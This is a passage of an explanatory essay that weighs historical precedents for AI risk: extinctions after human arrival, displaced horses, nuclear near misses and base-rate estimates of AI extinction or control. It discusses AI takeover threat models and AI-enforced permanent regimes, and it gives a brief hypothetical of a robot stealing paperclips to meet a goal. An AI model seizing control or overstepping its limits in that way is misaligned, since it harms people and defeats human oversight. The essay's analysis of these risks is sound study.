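Some groups never recovered. Lovell describes the Indigenous communities of the Caribbean islands as extinct, although many islanders have Taíno ancestors and some identify as Taíno today. Other peoples have recovered in number. The Maya make up roughly half of Guatemala's population, and Chile's 2024 census counted 1,623,073 Mapuche, according to El Ciudadano's *Census 2024*. The World Bank's *Indigenous Latin America* puts the region's Indigenous population at about 42 million, more than 80% of them in Mexico, Guatemala, Peru and Bolivia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Indigenous Peoples in Latin America*, estimates vary by roughly 15 million, partly because census questions differ.

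Most of the peoples who recovered were farmers with large populations, often in highlands. Enough of them survived each epidemic for the diseases to become ordinary childhood infections. The Mapuche also kept their independence until the late nineteenth century. In Peru and Ecuador, the people of the high Andes survived, while those on the coast almost disappeared.

Much of what these groups lost has not returned, even where their populations have recovered. The Indigenous population of the Americas is perhaps about as large as it was in 1492, while the world's population has grown more than fifteenfold. In Latin America 43% of Indigenous people are poor, more than twice the rate among non-Indigenous people. In Brazil the share of Indigenous people who speak an Indigenous language fell from 37% in 2010 to 29% in 2022, although the number of speakers rose, according to Latin American Post's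 *Brazil Counts Its Indigenous Nations and Finds a Larger Country*. Most of the lost languages, states and sacred places cannot be recovered, and non-Indigenous people still own most of the land.

### The disappearance of large animals

Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, half of all mammal species weighing more than 44 kg died out. Freitas-Groff takes this figure from the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, who also found that two-thirds of genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared. The losses were very uneven. Barnosky and colleagues compared the continents in 2004:

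| Continent | Share of large-mammal genera lost |
|---|---|
| Australia | 88% |
| South America | 83% |
| North America | 72% |
| Eurasia | A little over a third |
| Africa | About a fifth |

Humans and their relatives had lived in Africa and much of Eurasia for over a million years, so animals there had time to learn or evolve to avoid them. In Australia and the Americas, skilled hunters arrived among animals that had never seen a human. Published extinction percentages vary with the size limit and with whether researchers count species or genera, but the difference between continents is very large whichever method they use.

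The rival explanation is a changing climate, since many of the American losses came as the last ice age ended. Its supporters point out that evidence of hunting is scarce. Donald Grayson and David Meltzer accepted it for only five of the more than thirty genera that North America lost. Footprints in New Mexico suggest that people were there some 10,000 years before most of these animals vanished, which makes their arrival look less sudden. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that the decline of large animals in North America matched changes in temperature more closely than growth in the human population.

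Most of these lineages had survived many earlier warmings, which is the main problem with the climate explanation. The timing of extinctions on islands is also hard to explain by climate. Ground sloths died out on the American mainland about 11,000 years ago, but in the Caribbean they survived the same warming and disappeared several thousand years later, around the time people arrived. New Zealand lost all nine species of moa, a giant flightless bird, within about two centuries of human settlement, when the climate was fairly stable. In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared regions across the world and found that the history of human settlement predicted extinctions much better than climate change did, though climate seems to have mattered somewhat in Eurasia. Humans were probably the main cause in most places, and a changing climate probably made some populations easier to wipe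 out.

Large animals breed slowly, so even modest hunting could wipe them out, which makes the scarcity of kill sites less puzzling. Suppose a herd of 100,000 can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 5%. The herd shrinks by about 2% a year, and after 500 years about four animals are left. Hunters would probably notice, since the herd halves about every 35 years, but none need have wanted it to disappear, and they would have been better off if it had survived.

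### Working horses

Machines at first increased the demand for horses, as spinning machines had for weavers. Horses carried goods to and from railway stations and pulled reapers and other new farm machines. The United States had about 5 million horses and mules in 1850 and 26.5 million on farms in 1915. Then tractors and lorries took over the pulling.

| Year | Horses and mules on American farms |
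|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

The horse population fell by 88% in 45 years. Farmers sold many horses for slaughter, but fewer births could account for most of the decline. The country now has around 7 million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance in production, as horses had when tractors arrived. The comparison shows a limit to the usual reassurance that displaced workers can find other jobs if they accept lower pay. Suppose a horse can plough two acres a day and costs $1.50 a day to feed and stable. If farmers pay $2 an acre for ploughing, the horse earns $4 and is worth keeping. If tractors bring the price down to 50 cents, the horse earns $1 and its owner loses 50 cents a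 day, even though the horse gets only food and shelter for its work. There may always be some task at which a horse or a person is comparatively useful, but nothing guarantees that the task will pay enough to live on.

### The argument from loss of dominance

British towns borrowed money to build sewers, governments banned CFCs, and the Union army ended slavery. In each case, some group of people had the power to change course, though often not the group that was suffering. If AI systems held that power instead, we could infer little from these recoveries about what would happen next.

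Humanity as a whole stayed in charge throughout the industrial revolution, so it would probably have survived whether groups that lose dominance usually recover or usually perish. Its survival is therefore almost no evidence about what happens to such groups. That evidence has to come from groups that did lose dominance, and they fared much worse.

Bostrom made a similar comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on human decisions than on their own, and he argued that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, finds the comparison suggestive but not conclusive. He observes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much cleverer. Greater intelligence does not always bring dominance, so the argument applies only if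 AI would gain control.

Groups that lose dominance do not always die out. Mountain gorillas have increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them. Cattle number more than a billion because people eat them, though their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. The weaker group's fate seems to depend on whether the stronger one needs it, likes it or wants the same land. The cases therefore remove one reason for reassurance, but they do not establish that AI would be indifferent to people or would want what people have.

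### Property and votes

In 2015, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied to Leontief's comparison by pointing out that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote. People whose labour had become worthless could still live on dividends, or elect a government that taxed the owners of machines and paid everyone an income.

This reply is strong as long as people control governments and courts. Many people own almost nothing, so most of the protection would have to come from politics. But the handloom weavers' grandchildren did gain the vote and use it.

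It is much weaker if people lose that control, because property rights and votes protect people only as far as somebody enforces them. Indigenous Californians had lived on their land for thousands of years. In 1851 and 1852 federal agents negotiated 18 treaties that promised some of them reservations, but the Senate refused to ratify any of the treaties. An 1850 state law had barred courts from convicting a white man on an Indian's testimony. Indigenous Californians' claims failed because they had no power over the institutions that ruled on those claims.

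### The role of germs

If smallpox caused most of the deaths, the Americas may be a poor guide to what happens when a more capable group meets a less capable one. Europeans also conquered India and most of Africa, where disease gave them no comparable advantage. Colonial rule there brought massacres and terrible famines, but the conquerors did not replace the population, and these countries regained their independence within a century or two. On this evidence, conquest by a better-armed power is a disaster, but peoples usually survive it, and the Americas were an exception.

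Freitas-Groff answers that disease, predation and over-harvesting all involve one species expanding without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same by other means. This assumes that AI would be indifferent to humans, which is the point in dispute. A better answer is that disease and conquest made each other worse. After the Black Death, Europeans still held their land and governments, and their numbers recovered. Indigenous Americans faced invaders during their epidemics, and History News Network's *Guns, Empires and Indians* describes survivors too weak to resist raiders who took captives, land and goods.

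The objection is still a reason to give the Americas less weight. Without the epidemics, far more people would have survived, and Spain might not have conquered Mexico or Peru so quickly, if at all. But the objection does not apply to the horses, and probably not to most of the large animals.

### Being the builder

The most important difference between AI and all three cases is that people design AI, whereas neither the mammoths nor the people of Mexico could shape the newcomers they faced. People can test an AI system before they release it, train it to care about human welfare, and refuse to give it weapons or money. The closest precedent is the breeding of dogs from wolves, which produced an animal that is mostly safe to live with, but dogs never became more capable than their breeders.

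How well this protects people depends on how well developers can control what they build, and current methods are imperfect. A few companies build the most capable systems, but other people bear the risk. A company that expects a rival to go ahead anyway may take a chance that most people would refuse.

Even in Mexico, some people helped create the power that later ruled them. The Tlaxcalans, long-time enemies of the Aztecs, joined Hernán Cortés and supplied most of the army that took the Aztec capital in 1521. They had good reasons for the alliance, and Spain rewarded them with privileges other peoples did not get. But they still became subjects of the Spanish crown, and by then they were too weak to reverse their choice.

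## Nuclear weapons, where the worst outcome has not happened

The power loom, the cotton gin and the conquest of the Americas did harm year after year, and people at the time could see it. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, when two American bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nuclear weapons put almost nobody out of work and hardly changed most people's daily lives. The main exceptions were uranium miners and people who lived downwind of weapons tests.

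Some Cold War estimates of the deaths in a war between the superpowers exceeded 200 million, according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016). Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a famine that would kill 5 billion people, though critics doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air for years.

The disruption a technology causes is a poor measure of its risk of catastrophe. The dial telephone caused severe disruption without any such risk, while the hydrogen bomb has posed one for decades with very little disruption.

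### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. The Soviet navy had sent four diesel submarines to the area, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the captains had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack made a hole in the hull.

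On 27 October American warships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small practice charges as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the Soviet commanders later said the message never reached them.

The best-known account is the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, describes temperatures of 45 to 50 °C, men fainting in the bad air, and explosions like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel. After about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. He then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting two other officers, one of whom was Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

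Orlov credits Savitsky with controlling his anger. Orlov's account does not include the vote described in the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and only Arkhipov refused.

Other accounts describe a second scare after B-59 surfaced that night. American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the submarine, shone searchlights at it and fired cannon past it. Savitsky thought he was under attack, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down from the tower. Arkhipov, who was still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back.

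The witnesses disagree about how far the preparations went. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the order never reached the torpedo officer, according to the National Security Archive (2022). But according to Peace News's summary of Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, the crew had begun preparing to fire and had to close the torpedo doors again.

None of these witnesses saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public account, a 1997 talk, he played down the incident and left out his own part in it. He did say that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct and assumed he was at war.

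Savitsky probably ordered his crew to ready the torpedo at least once. Nobody knows whether he would have fired it, or whether Kennedy would have answered with a wider nuclear attack. But the submarine was out of contact with Moscow, so only the people on board could have stopped him.

### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected the launch of one American nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Investigators later blamed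 sunlight reflected from high clouds.

It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, although the common claim that he saved the world assumes it would have. The computer had already passed the alarm up the chain of command, where three higher levels, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If the leadership had believed the alarm, its most drastic step would probably have been a preliminary order to prepare the forces for retaliation.

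Such an order could still have been dangerous if the Americans had noticed it and responded. Petrov had no way of knowing what his superiors would do, so his decision took courage. But several more people would have had to make serious mistakes for the false alarm to start a war, so it probably came less close to causing a nuclear war than the incident on B-59 did.

### Counting the incidents

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) may contain the largest list of this kind. Its 60 incidents are the Second World War, which led to nuclear war, and 59 others that might have. The paper sorts them into 14 scenarios, such as a conventional war that escalates or a technical fault that looks like an attack.

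They drew on at least ten earlier surveys and did not try to find every incident. They think they found most of the relevant conventional wars but few of the incidents involving nuclear terrorism. American incidents are over-represented because the United States releases more of its records.

Baum and colleagues deliberately did not score how close each incident came to war, so their list is not a count of 60 narrow escapes. Some entries have become less alarming as historians learned more. Early reports claimed that Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons during the 1973 war. According to later testimony, her defence minister proposed demonstrating Israel's nuclear capability, and she refused.

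### What 81 years without nuclear war show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. The formula applied earlier to dangerous inventions, 0.5/(n + 1), gives a probability of about 0.6% a year. That probability covers any use in war, from one torpedo to thousands of missiles.

If the risk were exactly 0.6% every year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century would be about 46%. Uncertainty about the true rate lowers that figure. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.1%, which averages 0.6%. The chance over a century is then 10% in one case and 67% in the other, for an average of 38%. Allowing for every possible rate, the chance of m more years without nuclear war after n such years is roughly

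√(n / (n + m))

With n = 81 and m = 100 this is 67%, which leaves about one chance in three of a nuclear war.

That figure is only a rough guide. Starting from the other common prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 1.2% a year and 55% over a century. The record also cannot distinguish well between quite different levels of danger. Eighty-one years of peace would have a probability of 92% if the risk were 0.1% a year and 44% if it were 1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. (The bias from counting only survivors is probably small here, since most nuclear wars would leave somebody to record them.)

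### Why near misses can point either way

A long list of near misses sounds like evidence that the risk is higher than 0.6%. But the same list shows that people have contained a large number of incidents. Suppose there had been exactly 60 since 1945, or 0.74 a year, and none had led to war. By the same formula, the chance that the next incident leads to war is 0.5/61, or 0.8%. Multiplying the two gives

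0.74 × 0.8% ≈ 0.6% a year

which is where the estimate started. The number of near misses therefore changes nothing unless there is also some evidence of how close they came. Ten incidents that each had a one-in-five chance of causing a war would imply a risk of about 2.5% a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, they would imply about 0.01%.

Estimates that use near misses differ for this reason. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer, broke the path to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia into four steps. As Baum and colleagues describe, he used history to estimate that a triggering event happens 0.06 times a year and leads to a crisis like the one over Cuba a third of the time. He had no data for the last two steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, so he gave each a probability of between 10% and 50%. The result is

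0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.02% to 0.5% a year

The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, entirely because of the two guesses. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) included accidents and conventional wars as well as crises, and put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50%, equivalent to a constant risk of about 1% a year.

Incidents that remain secret could raise the estimates further. The public did not learn of the nuclear scare on B-59 until 1995, and China, Pakistan and North Korea reveal far less than Russia did in the 1990s.

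### Warheads, tests and knowledge

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The total has fallen by more than four-fifths, but between 2,100 and 2,200 of the remaining warheads are on missiles at high alert, and the rest could still destroy every large city in the countries that own them.

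Testing has almost stopped too. Governments have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices since 1945. The United States last tested one in 1992 and France in 1996. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) dates China's last test to 1996, India's and Pakistan's to 1998 and North Korea's most recent to 2017.

Some countries have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War ended and its white minority government prepared to give up power. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Sweden, Argentina and Brazil ended programmes that could have led to a bomb.

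Nobody has found a way to reverse the spread of knowledge about how to build nuclear weapons. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bomb design to try it using only public information, and within about three years they had produced a credible design. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building a working weapon also takes practical skills, which are lost if nobody uses them. The United States forgot how to make one material for its warheads and took years to relearn it, so lost skills would probably delay a country rather than stop it.

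The material for a nuclear weapon is easier to control than the knowledge of how to build one. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually comes from large plants that inspectors can watch. Governments can therefore reduce the danger greatly, but even if they destroyed every warhead, a determined country could build new ones.

### Arms control in 2026

Several of these reductions are now at risk. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. His government wants an agreement that includes China.

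The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks, but no negotiations on limits have begun. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, points out that the same countries made a stronger statement in 2022.

The long fall in the number of warheads may also be ending. SIPRI expects the total to start rising, as countries dismantle fewer old warheads and deploy more new ones. The number available for military use has already grown by about 130 in a year (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, and France announced in March that it would expand its arsenal.

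The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force. The United States and China are among the countries that have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

### Skill or luck

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful. He describes the incidents as ranging from "not-so-close" to "very distant". In 2014, Chatham House, a research institute in London, had instead concluded from similar evidence that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions.

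Governments learned from some of their mistakes. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after struggling to exchange messages during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape simulating a Soviet attack into a live American warning computer, and the air force then built a separate site for such tests. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, but SIPRI says both countries took steps to avoid escalation.

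Good procedures also make the outcome depend less on who is on duty. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models an American false alarm that has to pass through several stages of review before it can lead to a launch. If each of three stages let through one false alarm in ten, one in a thousand would get past all three. But a crisis makes everyone more willing to believe an alarm, and if each stage then let through half, one in eight would get past.

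The 1983 false alarm mostly supports the case for skill, because other people would probably have caught the error if Petrov had not. The B-59 incident supports the case for luck. The Soviet navy had sensibly put an experienced senior officer on board, but no procedure ensured that he would still be on the tower to see the American signal. The Americans did not know that the submarine they were harassing had a nuclear weapon.

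Stigler reports that Kennedy thought the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban crisis was "between one in three and even", but questions whether the danger was that great. If Kennedy was right, thirteen days in 1962 were about as dangerous as the whole next century would be, according to the formula.

Most incidents probably went no further because people handled them skillfully, although luck probably mattered a great deal in a few of the worst. If governments have become better at managing the danger, the future risk could be well below 0.6% a year. But that improvement would last only as long as the arrangements that support it, and some of those have lapsed. American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's nuclear bases under New START since 2020.

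## Which past events AI should be compared with

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can draw on the record since 1945. Superhuman AI has no such record, so a historical estimate of its dangers has to come from other events, and the result depends heavily on which ones. Comparing AI with electricity suggests decades of awkward adjustment. The arrival of humans in Australia, which was followed by the extinction of most of the continent's large animals, suggests a much worse outcome.

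### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes at once, and those classes usually have different base rates. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man will die within ten years. He smokes, runs marathons and has long-lived parents. Smokers, runners and people with long-lived parents die at different rates, and the insurer can't determine from those rates which group to use. Narrowing the group to men who are like him in every respect leaves only him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is worse for AI, because insurers can check their choices against millions of deaths, while AI forecasters have no comparable record.

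Psychologists have nevertheless found good reasons to start from base rates. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished an inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of a case, from an outside view, which asks how similar cases turned out. Kahneman had joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years. Freitas-Groff quotes Kahneman and Lovallo's conclusion that, if people apply both methods equally well, the outside view "is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". He also cites *Superforecasting*, in which Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

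This evidence comes from questions with plenty of precedents. Many teams have written curricula, and Tetlock's forecasters mostly predicted political and economic events within the next year or so, so he could score their predictions. Their success is much weaker evidence about forecasts of an event with no close precedent.

In his essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objected to the way people use the outside view. He argued that some people name a reference class, state its base rate and treat the matter as closed. Since base rates are supposed to be more reliable than intuition, they can then dismiss any objection as more intuition. A related complaint is that the argument turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a different class and the disagreement is never settled.

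Freitas-Groff replies that a base rate is a starting point for discussion, and that some reference classes are clearly more plausible than others. He adds that comparing classes shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or low probability. This is probably the best defence of the method, because two people who disagree about a probability can then argue about something more definite, such as whether AI resembles a new species.

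### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In 2023 Freitas-Groff collected dozens of base rates that might apply to superhuman AI and sorted them into six classes. The table gives his weighted average for each class over the first fifty years.

| Reference class | What he counted | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources under AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Extinctions and use of land after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.7% | 6.0% |
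| Past inventions | Inventions that seemed threatening, or that transformed society | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Product defects | Serious faults in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, and work that AI could automate | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons | 0.005% | – |
| Organisations | Resources that governments and companies control | – | 20% |

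The choice of cases within a class also matters, and can change an estimate based on the same extinctions by a factor of 450. The loss of large mammals as humans spread suggests an extinction rate of 50% for species that meet a much cleverer newcomer. But other great apes are clever as well, and Freitas-Groff knows of none that wiped out another species. Dividing the rate by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

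Dividing by eight seems too generous if the question is what happens when AI gains the kind of advantage that humans had, because orangutans never had it. But not dividing at all assumes that AI will gain that advantage.

Freitas-Groff weighted estimates equally by default, gave less weight to those that largely repeated each other, and made some adjustments by judgement. Among the classes, he gave most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. He concluded that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

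His central estimate is about 4% with an ordinary average and about 0.03% with a geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. The geometric average gives tiny estimates much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is 5%, while the geometric average is about 0.1%. Forecasters have arguments for both methods. Few readers would notice which one was used, but the choice changes his estimate more than a hundredfold.

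The estimates for AI control are much higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. This is partly because taking control does not require killing anyone. Governments and companies control a large share of the world's resources without having killed most of the people under them. The gap is also partly due to how Freitas-Groff built the comparison. In the species class, the figures for extinction and control are almost the same. But Freitas-Groff counts asteroids and exploding stars only towards extinction, which lowers that average, and governments and companies only towards control, which raises that one.

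The control figure is also an expected share of the world's resources, not a probability. A figure of 20% could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of them, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them. Freitas-Groff puts the risk of existential catastrophe somewhere between his figures for extinction and control, because such a catastrophe includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

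Freitas-Groff's numbers for AI itself are badly out of date because they use incidents recorded before 2023 and a 2017 estimate of how much work machines could do. They also contain mistakes. For example, the average for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest figure that went into it, 34.3%, which is impossible. He calls the exercise rough and does not recommend his results as the final word. It remains useful mainly for showing how much each comparison contributes to the answer.

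### Slow adoption, as with electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probability estimates of AI risk have no real basis. A sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and in their view AI risk has neither. They still compare AI with electricity and the internet to learn how technologies spread, but not to estimate how often they end in disaster.

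They call AI "normal" because they expect it to matter as much as electricity did, and to take effect as slowly. After a technology is invented, somebody has to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change around them. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

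Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they could not safely learn by trial and error on the road. They think this slowness makes AI safer, since people will see a system fail at small tasks before they trust it with large ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Where competition tempts companies to neglect safety, they expect regulation to work as it did for steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. They leave military AI out of the argument.

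Narayanan and Kapoor have restated this view several times. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces it to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They call this claim "almost tautological" and say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it. But they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human help.

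Narayanan (2026) made that exception more prominent in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He also reported that the AI agents his team tested had become far more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent that succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time can do those tasks unsupervised, whereas one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time needs supervision on every task.

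In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They have founded a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

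AI Futures Project, which produced the "AI 2027" scenario, disagrees. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and lead to systems that can overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan answers that many limits are outside the laboratory. Trials of a new drug, for example, still need thousands of patients and often take 10 to 15 years, however clever the drug's designer is.

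The slow spread of electricity is a good reason to expect AI to change the economy as a whole slowly. Applying the same argument to safety requires assuming that AI can do catastrophic harm only after people have adopted it widely in important work. Electrification took forty years because the average factory changed slowly, but a small group using AI to make a biological weapon would not have to wait for the average hospital or factory to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to this risk by controlling the supply of dangerous materials and strengthening other defences. These measures may work, but the history of electricity is not evidence that they will.

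They name several things that would count against their view. One is rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work, before regulators can react. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did, that would cast doubt on their belief that people with good tools can keep up with AI.

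### If AI is normal, it may still be painful

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the comparison with past technologies but draws a gloomier conclusion. It argues that the largest technological changes first harmed most of the people they affected, and that the benefits went to later generations. Its main examples are farming and industry.

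The essay widens the sample with ChatGPT's list of the five largest technological transformations in history: farming, writing, metalworking, industry powered by fossil fuels, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. ChatGPT was then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people it first affected, and it produced one for all five. The case against writing, for example, was that in its early days it mostly helped palaces and temples to collect taxes and direct labour. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot can make a plausible case for almost anything. According to the essay, the question was also leading, and a more neutral version had produced a list of benefits.

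The two main examples are also less clear than the essay suggests. It says more than a third of Britain's population worked in factories in 1840, but most workers at the time were still in trades that machines had barely changed. Real wages probably rose slowly during Engels' pause, and the evidence on early farmers' health is too mixed to support the essay's claim of ten thousand years of misery.

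The essay is more convincing about why some technologies hurt people at first. Vaccines, sanitation and refrigerators help their users directly, and did good almost immediately. Technologies that change production or help large groups coordinate tend to benefit the already powerful, who can then use them against everyone else. AI could belong to both groups, but its effects on work and government look more like those of the second.

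The essay puts the length of the bad period at 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry, and suggests that AI might continue the trend. Another hundredfold reduction would give one year, but two numbers are too few to establish a trend. The essay also stresses that the severity of the bad period matters as much as its length. It offers two-to-one odds that, if superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that there was a time when AI clearly did more harm than good.

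One reader objected that by AD 1000 there were probably more well-off people than there had been people of any kind before farming. The author replied that this is no comfort to anyone facing a worse life now. Another reader thought modern institutions might handle AI better than earlier societies handled their transitions, as Norway has managed its oil better than many poorer countries. The author doubted the example, because oil is a smaller part of Norway's economy, but agreed that regulation had stopped the worst abuses of industrialisation. A third reader observed that big cities were deadly and children worked long before factories existed, so industry did not create all the harms of the period. This reader also thought electricity and telephones had spread fairly smoothly, and the author accepted that electrification was a doubtful case.

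The conclusion depends on these few transformations being a fair sample, and on AI sharing whatever made them harmful. Historians could test the first assumption by listing major technologies before looking at their effects. If most had helped ordinary people within a few years, the essay would be wrong about history. Evidence about AI itself is harder to use, because the essay discounts today's benefits on the grounds that farming and industry also began well, with more food and more jobs. That is reasonable for a while, but if wages and health were still improving ten years after AI had spread through most workplaces, the prediction would look wrong.

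Even if the essay is right, it mainly gives a base rate for disruption during transitions, because most of the harms it lists did not threaten humanity's survival.

### If AI removes the causes of change

MacAskill also expects AI to break with the past, but his concern is that bad outcomes could become permanent. Regimes and moral beliefs have always changed eventually, but he thinks they have done so for reasons that advanced AI could remove. In his essay for Forethought, he compares this history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

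Death eventually removes even the most secure ruler, but digital minds would not have to age. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the government, police and army with copies. Children also never quite share their parents' values, but if most new minds were AI systems, their designers could choose what they valued. A dictator would not need secret police if the whole population had been made loyal. A democracy could also fix its moral views in place, including the mistaken ones, if its citizens passed them on exactly to the next generation.

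Rivalry has also kept societies changing, because outsiders conquer or outcompete regimes. MacAskill thinks a country with a small lead in AI might pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that every country kept what it had indefinitely.

MacAskill, drawing on work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI to enforce the constitution, put loyal AI systems in charge of the police and army, and store copies of the original AI in several places. It would occasionally reload the original AI to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

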